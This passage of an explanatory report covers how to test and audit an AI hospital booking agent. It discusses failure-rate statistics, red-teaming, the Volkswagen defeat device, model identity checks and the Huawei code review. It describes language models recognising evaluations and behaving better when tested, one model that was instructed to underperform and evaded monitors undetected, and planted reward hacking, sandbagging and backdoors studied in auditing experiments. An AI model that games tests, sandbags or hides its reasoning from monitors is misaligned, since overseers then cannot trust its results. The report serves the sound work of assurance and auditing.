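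The supplier might offer a second AI model as the judge, or as a permanent check on the agent's writes. If the agent errs once in 1,000 writes and the checker misses one error in 1,000, the rate of undetected errors is 1 in a million only if the checker does as well on the letters that confused the agent as on all the others. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

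In practice, engineers accept a much higher limit. According to *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010), testing before release can generally show failure rates of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per hour. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. A plant that needs a lower failure rate has to add a separate safety mechanism. The failure rate claimed for the booking agent, 1 in 10,000 writes, is at that limit, so it is ambitious but testable. If the supplier had claimed 1 in a million, the officer could reasonably have refused to consider the number.

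The supplier can also make its claim for a shorter period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a regulator who certifies an aircraft type needs confidence only in its first six months with a small fleet, rather than its whole lifetime. After that, there is more experience to judge by. If the agent completes 30,000 test writes without a serious error, the T / (T + t) rule gives a 91% chance that it will complete the next 3,000 live writes without one.

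### Starting from a partial belief

The 95% in the test-count formula means that an agent at the claimed limit would fail the test 95 times in 100. It isn't the probability that this agent meets the claim. To get that probability, the officer has to estimate how likely the claim was before testing, then update that estimate with the test results using Bayes' theorem.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate, and hardly anyone has grounds for one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape the reviewer assumed for the prior.

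Conservative Bayesian inference requires the reviewer to state only the part of the prior that they can defend, such as "I am 80% sure that the error rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000". Many complete priors agree with that statement, and the method uses whichever leads to the least favourable conclusion. Salako and Zhao credit Bishop and colleagues with introducing the method in 2011, and researchers including Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini and Zhao have developed it since.

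Write θ for the reviewer's initial confidence (here 0.8), ε for the rate it refers to (1 in 100,000) and p for the less demanding limit that the reviewer wants to sign for (1 in 10,000). After n tests without a failure, the probability that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

We can imagine 100 agents about which the officer knows equally little. In the least favourable case, 80 of them have an error rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, as bad as the officer's statement allows. The other 20 have a rate just above 1 in 10,000, where bad agents are hardest to tell from good ones. If each agent makes 17,300 test writes, about 67 of the 80 good agents and three or four of the 20 bad ones will finish without an error. About 95% of the agents with a clean record are therefore good.

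So the officer needs 17,300 clean writes instead of 29,956, if the 80% is justified. The number changes a great deal with the starting belief:

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean writes needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical formula requires 275 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

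The obvious weakness is the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at earlier systems that passed similar checks and using the fraction that turned out to be as good as hoped. Someone may have that record for the safety systems of a nuclear plant, but for booking agents built on language models the record is short, and most of it belongs to the suppliers. An officer who takes the 80% from the supplier's brochure is accepting the supplier's claim in place of almost half of the testing.

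The method does make the borrowed confidence explicit and limit the claims it can support. However long the clean run, the officer in the example can never claim a rate better than 1 in 100,000, because the initial statement gives no grounds for one. A single failure also means much more testing. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion miles after one death, and the conservative method requires 3.88 billion. The least favourable prior is now one in which good cars would almost never have an accident, so one death is strong evidence that the car is not one of them.

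The method can also carry some evidence over to a new version, though less than one might expect. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim above, and its maker then updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, no more driving is necessary. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs another 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a move to a new setting. With 200 clean trials in the new setting, 1,000 clean trials from the old one raise the assessor's confidence from 84% to about 90%, and further old trials add almost nothing. These results are discouraging for a supplier that updates its agent every fortnight.

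### Attacking the system instead of sampling

The agent drops the urgent flag from letters dated 29 February. A random sample of last year's letters would never reveal this fault, because last year had no such date, but a tester who thinks of leap years can find it with one letter. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, has the same advantage, because the testers choose cases where they expect trouble and skip the thousands of ordinary requests that the agent handles well.

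Because of that choice, their results don't give a failure rate. If the agent gives way to 5 of 100 hostile messages, the 5% applies only to those messages and the people who wrote them, and a more skilful team might have got 40%. Littlewood and Strigini make much the same point about stress testing, which they regard as at best an aid to finding bugs. They point out that software usually fails on a particular, unobvious combination of events, so a tester can't raise the load by a known amount and infer how reliable the software is under normal conditions, as an engineer might with a bridge.

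An attack that fails can still be good evidence of safety. Kaur shows that the strength of this evidence depends on how much the attack's success rate differs between safe and unsafe models. For example, an attack might succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. It would take about 4,400 harmless-looking prompts, none of them bringing out harm, to shift the odds as far if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing out harm in an unsafe model and half that chance in a safe one. But an attack that succeeds against 90% of both safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails. The usual red-team score, the share of attacks that succeed, is the same in both cases.

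Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. To measure them for a real attack, someone would have to try it on several models already known to be safe or unsafe, and a hospital doesn't have such a collection. For now, the officer can use the idea mainly to ask the red team whether this attack has ever worked on a system like the hospital's, and whether a safe system has ever resisted it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* tries to predict the risks of large-scale use from a small test. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries to the much larger number that users will send. These probabilities give more information about each query than a pass or fail result would. The forecast depends on the test queries resembling real ones, and the paper does not study what happens when they differ.

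The officer can sometimes estimate how often a known fault will cause failures from how common its trigger is. About 1 letter in 1,461 carries the date 29 February, averaged over four years. If a fifth of letters are urgent and each letter leads to one write, the agent loses the flag in about 1 write in 7,300. That rate alone exceeds the claimed 1 in 10,000, whatever the 30,000 random tests showed. The supplier will presumably correct the fault, but the corrected agent will need new tests because a correction can introduce new faults.

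The same calculation doesn't work for hostile messages. The hospital can count dates in its archive, but it doesn't know how many patients will try to trick the agent into giving them an earlier slot. That number would also change after the first success, because a patient who finds wording that works can use it again and pass it on.

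## When behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

The test counts so far apply only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently in tests than on the road.

### Two Volkswagens in the laboratory and on the road

American regulators judge a car's exhaust mainly by a laboratory test. The car runs on a chassis dynamometer, a large treadmill for vehicles, and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports measurements taken on the road, with portable equipment in three diesel cars driven over five routes in California, through cities, along highways and up and down hills. The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to slides from CAFEE (2019),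 the researchers' centre at West Virginia University.

Both Volkswagens passed the laboratory test. The limit for nitrogen oxides is about 0.043 grams per kilometre, and the Jetta emitted 0.022 and the Passat 0.016. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

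Some gap between road and laboratory emissions is normal. Carder said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a difference of three to four times would not have surprised the testers. The Jetta's emissions on the road were roughly 30 to 70 times its laboratory figure. Emissions should have been lower in the road tests, because they began with a warm engine and the laboratory test includes a cold start, which usually raises emissions.

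The cause was software that detected an emissions test and turned the cars' full emission controls on only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The agency issued its notice of violation in September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report.

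The laboratory figures were accurate, but they were almost no guide to emissions on the road, because a clean car and a car with this software would both pass the test. More passes, however many, would only have confirmed that the software recognised the test reliably.

Thompson and colleagues found the discrepancy without reading any of Volkswagen's code. They checked the cars with a fault-code scanner, which showed nothing wrong, and then measured their emissions on the road. They could not tell from these measurements why the road and test figures differed, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested.

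### Counting tests that the system recognises

The second claim in the booking agent's safety case is that no rare input makes the agent behave differently. An input that did so could be an odd referral letter, such as one dated 29 February, but it could also be some sign that the agent is in real use. Such a sign would be present in every real booking and absent from every test.

Suppose the agent leaves out a patient's request for an interpreter in 1% of ordinary bookings. If it behaves the same way in tests, 299 clean tests are enough to rule out a fault this common at 95% confidence, by the formula for test counts. Now suppose that the agent recognises a share r of the tests and makes no mistakes in those. A fault with rate p in ordinary use then shows in only p(1 − r) of the tests, and the number of clean tests needed becomes

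n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p(1 − r))

with α at 0.05, as before.

| Share of tests that the agent recognises | Clean tests needed to rule out a 1% fault |
|---|---|
| None | 299 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 90% | 2,995 |
| 99% | 29,956 |
| All | No number is enough |

If the officer runs 299 tests on an agent that recognises 99% of them as tests, the agent has a 97% chance of passing, even though it fails one patient in a hundred.

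The officer doesn't know r and can't work it out from clean results. A more careful starting belief doesn't help either. Suppose the officer starts out thinking there is one chance in ten that the agent recognises every test and behaves well only in tests. Both this agent and a faultless one would pass every test, so after 30,000 clean tests the officer should still think there is one chance in ten.

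A test account is also easy to recognise, because its patients are made up and nobody else is editing its calendar. Someone had to decide to make the Volkswagen software detect the test, but a system built on a language model may be able to detect one without anyone having planned it, in which case an honest supplier might not know that it can.

### AI models that recognise evaluations

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) collects some early evidence of it. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had to retrieve a piece of information, it remarked, without prompting, that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 transcripts of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, it often identified them correctly and understood their purpose.

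The UK's AI Security Institute later asked two of Anthropic's models, after each interaction, whether it had been an evaluation (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of being tested.

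If Opus 4.6 behaved perfectly in every test it could identify, the 299 tests in the table would rise to 549, which is tolerable. This calculation is rough, because a model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily act on that knowledge, and because a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. A model that took everything for a test would detect 100% of tests, but this would do no harm, since it would also be on its best behaviour with real patients.

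There is similar evidence from inside the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values. In all six, a probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, which means that, given one of each, it would pick out the test more than seven times in ten. Guessing would score 0.5. This shows that the distinction is present in the network, but a probe can find a distinction that the model never uses.

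The best evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter that awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that inserting or removing passages about being evaluated in models' written reasoning changed the rate of covert actions. The same paper cites a finding that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested. This is only a correlation, but it should concern a reviewer because a system could look safer in tests than it is in use.

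Developers now report the problem themselves in system cards, which describe the test results of new models. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had improved on most measures of alignment but showed "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". In June it called the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded in Claude Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized". At the end of June it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being evaluated.

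In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Six days later, it added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh it alongside the failures that remained, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI also explained in the update that its measure of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, covers only the reasoning the model writes out. OpenAI uses "oversight gaming" for the worse case, where the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what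 the test result means.

The restriction to written reasoning is serious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations and evade the monitors, it could do so undetected. OpenAI points out that it had pushed the model to do this, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. It still concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

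An outside critic had already made a similar complaint about Anthropic. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness, because monitors that read a model's reasoning miss anything that doesn't appear in the text. It adds that the evaluating models came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critic claims that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

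Professional evaluators disagree about how much test results can show about a model's behaviour in use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI systems, thinks it is very difficult to generalise much from results beyond the settings tested. But he also sees fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, counts test results among the best evidence available.

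These views are easier to reconcile if we treat failures and passes differently. Misbehaviour in a test reveals a fault whether or not the model recognised the test, so evaluations remain a good way to find faults. A pass is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use if the model recognised the test. Such recognition can also distort comparisons between models. For example, OpenAI ran Astra and its predecessor in a simulation built from more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Tasks taken from real work are probably harder to recognise as a test than invented ones. But if Astra recognised the simulation more often than its predecessor did, that might explain part of the improvement.

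### The case for looking inside

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain hidden behaviour that no feasible number of queries will find. It also proves that in some kinds of model, even full access to the weights will not reveal this behaviour. No one should therefore sign the supplier's second claim as it stands.

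Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access because testers have to guess which inputs are relevant, so without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can show that a system has no failures. A developer who knows the tests can make this worse by correcting the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

One example is a language model that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, an auditor can compare the answers it gives conservative and liberal users, but may miss the tailoring by asking about the wrong topics. With access to the internals, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers on any topic.

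The same reasoning applies to evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that probes could distinguish tests from real use in all six of its models. If no probe could do this, a reviewer would have good grounds for expecting a pass to hold in real use, but that argument doesn't apply to these models.

Deeper access would also help auditors search for triggers. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, whereas a black-box tester has to estimate this from many queries. The auditor can also alter the model's internal values directly and see what it might do, without first finding an input that produces those values. Casper and colleagues think this is especially useful for detecting hidden triggers and deception, which black-box testers may never find.

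Outside-the-box information also helps, but differently, by showing the officer where to look. For example, the booking agent's training records might show that the supplier had rewarded it for passing the supplier's own acceptance test. The officer would then know to distrust that test, without needing the model weights.

Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for interpreting internals are imperfect, and that nobody has yet thoroughly analysed a large model. Critics of white-box auditing could add that immature tools may mislead an auditor who would have done better without them. Researchers have tested this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it.

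### Searching for planted behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment, in which Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking and then trained it to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means pursuing a high score from the training process instead of doing the task as intended. Four teams investigated the model with auditing tools without knowing the objective, and three of them found it.

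That result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams, and nobody can repeat the game with people who already know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that the game also included no models without a hidden objective. The three successes therefore don't show how often the same teams would have reported a hidden objective in a model that had none.

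Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, designed a harder game about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. A sandbagging model looks less capable under test than it is, much as the Volkswagens looked cleaner than they were. A red team prepared five models, of which two underperformed in certain tests and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the investigators. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to work out which were which. It could study the models' answers, vary the prompts and probe the models' internals, but it could not retrain them.

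The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. In a second round, with 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

Taylor and colleagues blame the first result mainly on the black-box methods, because the harmless models had habits that made their answers look suspicious. The probes did better and correctly indicated sandbagging in one model across many tasks. But the same habits also caused false alarms in the probes, and the blue team found the probe readings hard to interpret and trust.

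Retraining worked best. After being trained on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagging model showed its full ability. Some of the harmless models also improved, so the method couldn't reliably identify which models were sandbagging. That hardly matters to a reviewer who wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is the one to use. A reviewer checking a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability could reasonably ask whether the developer retrained a copy in this way before measuring that ability.

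The experiment used only ten models, counting a practice round, and one blue team, so it can't give reliable detection rates. The red team built the sandbagging in deliberately, and Taylor and colleagues note that sandbagging that arises by itself might be easier or harder to catch.

*AuditBench* replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which can repeat the investigation as often as necessary. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattering users, secretly favouring one country's interests, and writing programs that pass a test by containing the expected answers. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

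| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the investigator has begun, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal values to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

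The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped on one group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, they made the investigator perform slightly worse than with chat alone. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

The critics are right that these tools can mislead. The honesty adjustment is the clearest case, because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on false leads. Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence and the investigator failed to use it. One white-box tool showed that a model was representing the formats of programming-competition problems, a strong hint that the model habitually wrote the expected test answers into its code, but the investigator asked it general questions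 about coding and moved on.

The investigator also misused black-box evidence. It did worse overall when it had summaries of conversations from an automated black-box audit, because it relied on them and explored less. Some of these failures may disappear with a better investigator, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. The one they tested ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was far from the strongest model of its time.

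The tools ranked differently in the two experiments, probably partly because the models were prepared differently. The red team in the sandbagging game built its models to defeat the blue team's methods. The models in *AuditBench* had only learned not to confess, and some of them showed their behaviour in ordinary answers, so good questioning can succeed against them. One of them gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped expose it, but when a black-box tool had the model write the user's messages, it invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator worked out the rest.

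*AuditBench* probably also makes the task look easier than a real review. Every model had a planted behaviour to find, so the success rates don't reflect how often a reviewer would wrongly report one in a model that had none. A reviewer with ten guesses would also still have to decide which to believe. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a behaviour planted by brief extra training may leave clearer traces than one that develops throughout training.

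The hospital officer's access also differs from the investigator's, though both are called "black-box". The investigator could set the system prompt, and the best tools need control over the exact text that enters the model. The officer's test account allows neither, but the supplier could grant both without handing over the weights. On this evidence, the officer would gain more from them than from a probe that nobody at the hospital can interpret.

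### Testing the agent on real bookings

The officer can also measure the system in use, as the testers in California did. Suppose the agent begins work in one clinic. Each evening, a clerk checks a random sample of that day's bookings against the referral letters, before any of the patients attend. The agent makes each booking before the clerk draws the sample, so it cannot treat the sampled bookings differently.

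If 299 such bookings are all correct, the officer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the clinic's bookings are wrong, however good the agent is at recognising tests. At a minute each, the checking takes about five hours. The result still depends on the clerk noticing errors and on the agent treating a supervised trial like ordinary service. If the agent's instructions mention the trial, the officer should have that line removed before the trial starts.

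The sample cannot establish the second claim. Like any random sample, it can miss a rare trigger such as the leap-year date, and an agent that behaves well in one clinic may meet a different trigger in another. The officer instead requests a narrower claim about a stated list of odd inputs. With that claim, the supplier should also report how many of its tests used real requests and whether anyone looked for differences between the agent's behaviour in tests and in live use.

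## Confirming that the system tested is the system in use

A sample of live bookings measures the agent that made them. The other test results in the safety case come from the supplier's tests or the officer's test account, and they apply to the hospital's live service only if the service runs the same system that was tested. Suppose the officer is 80% sure that it does, and knows nothing about any other version. Even if testing made the officer certain that the tested agent meets its error limit, they could vouch for the live one with only 80% confidence, and another 100,000 error-free test writes would not raise that figure.

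For an AI system, at least seven things have to match:

| Part | A mismatch in the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The supplier saves money by running a compressed copy of the model |
| System prompt | A line added for one hospital tells the agent to fill empty slots first |
| Filters | Someone turns off the filter that catches instructions typed by patients |
| Routing | At busy times, requests go to a smaller model that the officer never tested |
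| Tools | The agent gains the ability to send text messages |
| Permissions | An administrator widens the agent's database account for a repair and forgets to narrow it again |
| Schema version | The hospital adds an allergy code that the mapping turns into "none" |

The supplier controls most of the items on this list, but the hospital controls the database permissions and its own side of the schema, so neither can confirm the whole list alone. Comparing version numbers isn't enough either, because different components can have the same number. British inspectors found components in Huawei's telecoms equipment that had the same version number but significantly different contents.

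### Huawei's source code and the software in British networks

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury in November 2010, under an agreement with the British government. The centre belonged to Huawei, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examined the source code of equipment that British phone and internet companies used. From 2014 an oversight board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported on the centre to the government's National Security Adviser.

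Programmers write source code, and a build process translates it into the binary, the file that the equipment runs. The inspectors needed to know that the binaries in British networks were built from the source code they read. They planned to build each product themselves and compare the result with the version Huawei shipped, a check they called binary equivalence. They first tried this in 2011. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, it was impossible because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British companies had bought.

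In 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board still concluded in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. By the end of that year Huawei had delivered its code again, with more code in every package than in the previous delivery. But Huawei's engineers could not reliably build the same binary twice. They examined four products from different product groups and found the problem in all four. After much work by both sides, one of the four could be built repeatably.

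The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, published that July, offered "only limited assurance" because nobody could trace the code the centre had examined to the software in use. The board also worried that Huawei's products used ageing software from another company, some of it security-critical, that would lose normal support in 2020 while the products were still in service.

In March 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported no material progress. No British company could install the one repeatable version, because it depended on software versions their networks lacked. The centre had also worked out why the builds differed. Huawei's engineers started builds on machines that still held files from earlier ones. Some of their tools were long out of support and could produce different output from the same input, and some products contained several copies of the same component.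 The government's cyber-security agency (the NCSC) and its predecessor had been asking Huawei for proper configuration management since 2010.

By the time of the 2020 report, the centre had matched eight builds, which gave the board confidence that inspectors had examined those particular products, but the board still offered only limited assurance. In 2019 the centre had found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed-line networks, and Huawei's repair added a command that switched off some of the product's protective checks. The four mobile networks were also running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so the inspectors had to analyse each one. Huawei provided matching code for eight builds in 2020 too, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* found "no overall improvement" in the quality of its software engineering and security.

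The centre had far more access than the hospital will ever get. It held the source code for years, and the board considered its analysts world-class. Outside auditors repeatedly found no major concerns about its independence. But until the builds matched, its findings might have applied to software that nobody was running. Once they matched, the inspectors could be sure that some of the software in use was badly written. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

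The board had written in 2019 that a proven link between source and binary gives no assurance of quality or security. The same is true of all the technical methods for confirming a system's identity. They can prove that something hidden is unchanged, or that it passed a stated test, but not that it is safe. If the booking agent drops the urgent flag from letters dated 29 February, a perfect match across all sites would mean that every hospital has the fault.

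### Sealing a list of settings

The method that takes the least effort uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a different file that gives the same string. The string therefore identifies the file, and it doesn't reveal the contents.

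The supplier of the booking agent could use hashes as follows:

1. On the day the tests begin, it writes a list of the model file, prompts, filter settings, routing rules, tools, permissions and schema mapping, with a hash of each.
2. It hashes the whole list and gives that one string to the officer, who records the date.
3. Each night, the supplier's software recalculates the string from the settings of the live service and sends it to the hospital.
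4. If the string changes, the hospital asks which item on the list has changed.

The officer never has to see a prompt. If a dispute arises later, the supplier can show the list to an inspector, who can hash it and confirm that it is the original, not one written after the incident. Short settings can be guessed from their hashes. If the hidden item is a threshold between 1 and 100, for example, anyone with its hash can try all 100 values and find the one that matches, so the supplier has to add a long random number to each item before hashing it.

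A matching hash proves that two lists of settings are identical, but not that the list is complete or that the live service uses those settings. If the supplier left a routing rule off the list, that rule could change every day without affecting the hash. The supplier's software also calculates the hash, so it could send the old one even after the live settings have changed.

The method also can't distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from a new instruction, because both change the string completely. The supplier should therefore separately list settings that legitimately differ between hospitals, such as clinic names. Otherwise no two sites would match, and staff would soon ignore the alarm.

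### Rebuilding software from its source

Comparing hashes can show that two copies of a program are identical, but it takes a reproducible build to show which source code they came from. The supplier publishes or deposits the source code along with an exact description of the tools and settings used to build the program. Someone else then repeats the build on a clean machine and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the supplier's program. If the hashes match, the program came from that source, and anyone who reviews the source is reviewing the right code.

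The comparison is usually exact, though the Huawei inspectors would accept binaries that were equivalent but not identical if Huawei could explain the differences. A match doesn't show that the source code is any good, or that a particular site has installed the resulting program. A corrupted build tool could also insert the same hidden code into both builds.

For the booking agent, this method covers the conventional software that surrounds the model and reads letters, calls the database and applies the filters. It is much less useful for the model itself. In principle, someone could rebuild the weights by repeating the training, but this would be enormously expensive, and small differences in the order of calculations would probably produce slightly different weights anyway. A hash can identify the weights file, but there is no readable source to compare the file with.

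### Comparing the answers of two services

Hashing and rebuilding both need the supplier's cooperation. Without it, the officer can still compare the behaviour of two services, such as the test account and the live agent. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give two different answers to one question. A statistical test can account for this by comparing the overall pattern of many answers.

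Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for people who reach a language model over the internet through a company that hosts it. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the hosted service and to a trusted reference copy. For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the sets

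If the two services run the same model in the same way, answers from different services resemble each other as much as answers from the same service do, and the result is close to zero. To estimate how much the result varies by chance, the tester repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the reference copy alone and compares them in the same way. The test flags the service if its result is larger than 95% of the results from these comparisons.

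In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected altered models with a median success rate of 77.4%. The alterations included compressing the weights and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test could also detect small amounts of retraining, even when the retraining used computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much worse at detecting the mildest compression.

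Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. The test flagged 11 of them. If all 31 had been serving Meta's published weights, it would have been expected to flag only one or two by mistake. Some of the 11 differed more from the published weights than a different model would have.

The test is less reliable at catching a substitution within the same model family. The officer has most reason to expect this kind, because a routing rule that sends simple requests to a cheaper model may well choose one from the same family. When Gao and colleagues compared different models, the test always distinguished them, except for pairs within the Llama family. It distinguished a large Llama model from a small one of the same generation only about 75% of the time.

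A supplier could also switch models for only some requests. If it recognised test prompts, it could send them to the genuine model and other requests to a substitute, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions when they detected a test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) criticises earlier methods because a provider could recognise their specially crafted prompts, and instead identifies models from one-token answers to trivial questions.

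More recent tests are cheaper and more precise. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies a model from one-word answers to questions such as "Name a color", because each model repeatedly favors certain odd answers. Of 96 services, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One had substituted another model, one was consistent with a different reasoning setting, and two remained unexplained. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the false alarms that arise because honest companies run the same model in slightly different ways. Its test stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 ordinary honest services tested, and could detect a service that substituted another model for 10% of requests. It took a few hundred requests and cost a few cents in charges, but the tester needs a copy of the genuine model to score the answers.

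The hospital has no such copy, because the supplier's model is private. The officer could instead save 250 answers on the day of acceptance and compare the live service with them every month. Gao and colleagues suggest using their test this way to check whether a service has changed. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, though, 12 monthly tests have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The officer should therefore repeat a failed test with new answers before complaining to the supplier.

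*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass doesn't certify that a provider is serving the model faithfully, because the test compares only the answers sampled. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a finding by Cai and colleagues that tests relying only on a service's output are unreliable at detecting subtle substitutions. It adds that a provider's routine operations can break the link between the model someone evaluated and the one customers now use, even though the provider believes it has served the same model throughout.

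The comparison also detects only changes that affect the answers. If an administrator gives the agent permission to change another table, its replies to 25 referral letters will probably stay the same.

### Hardware that reports what it is running

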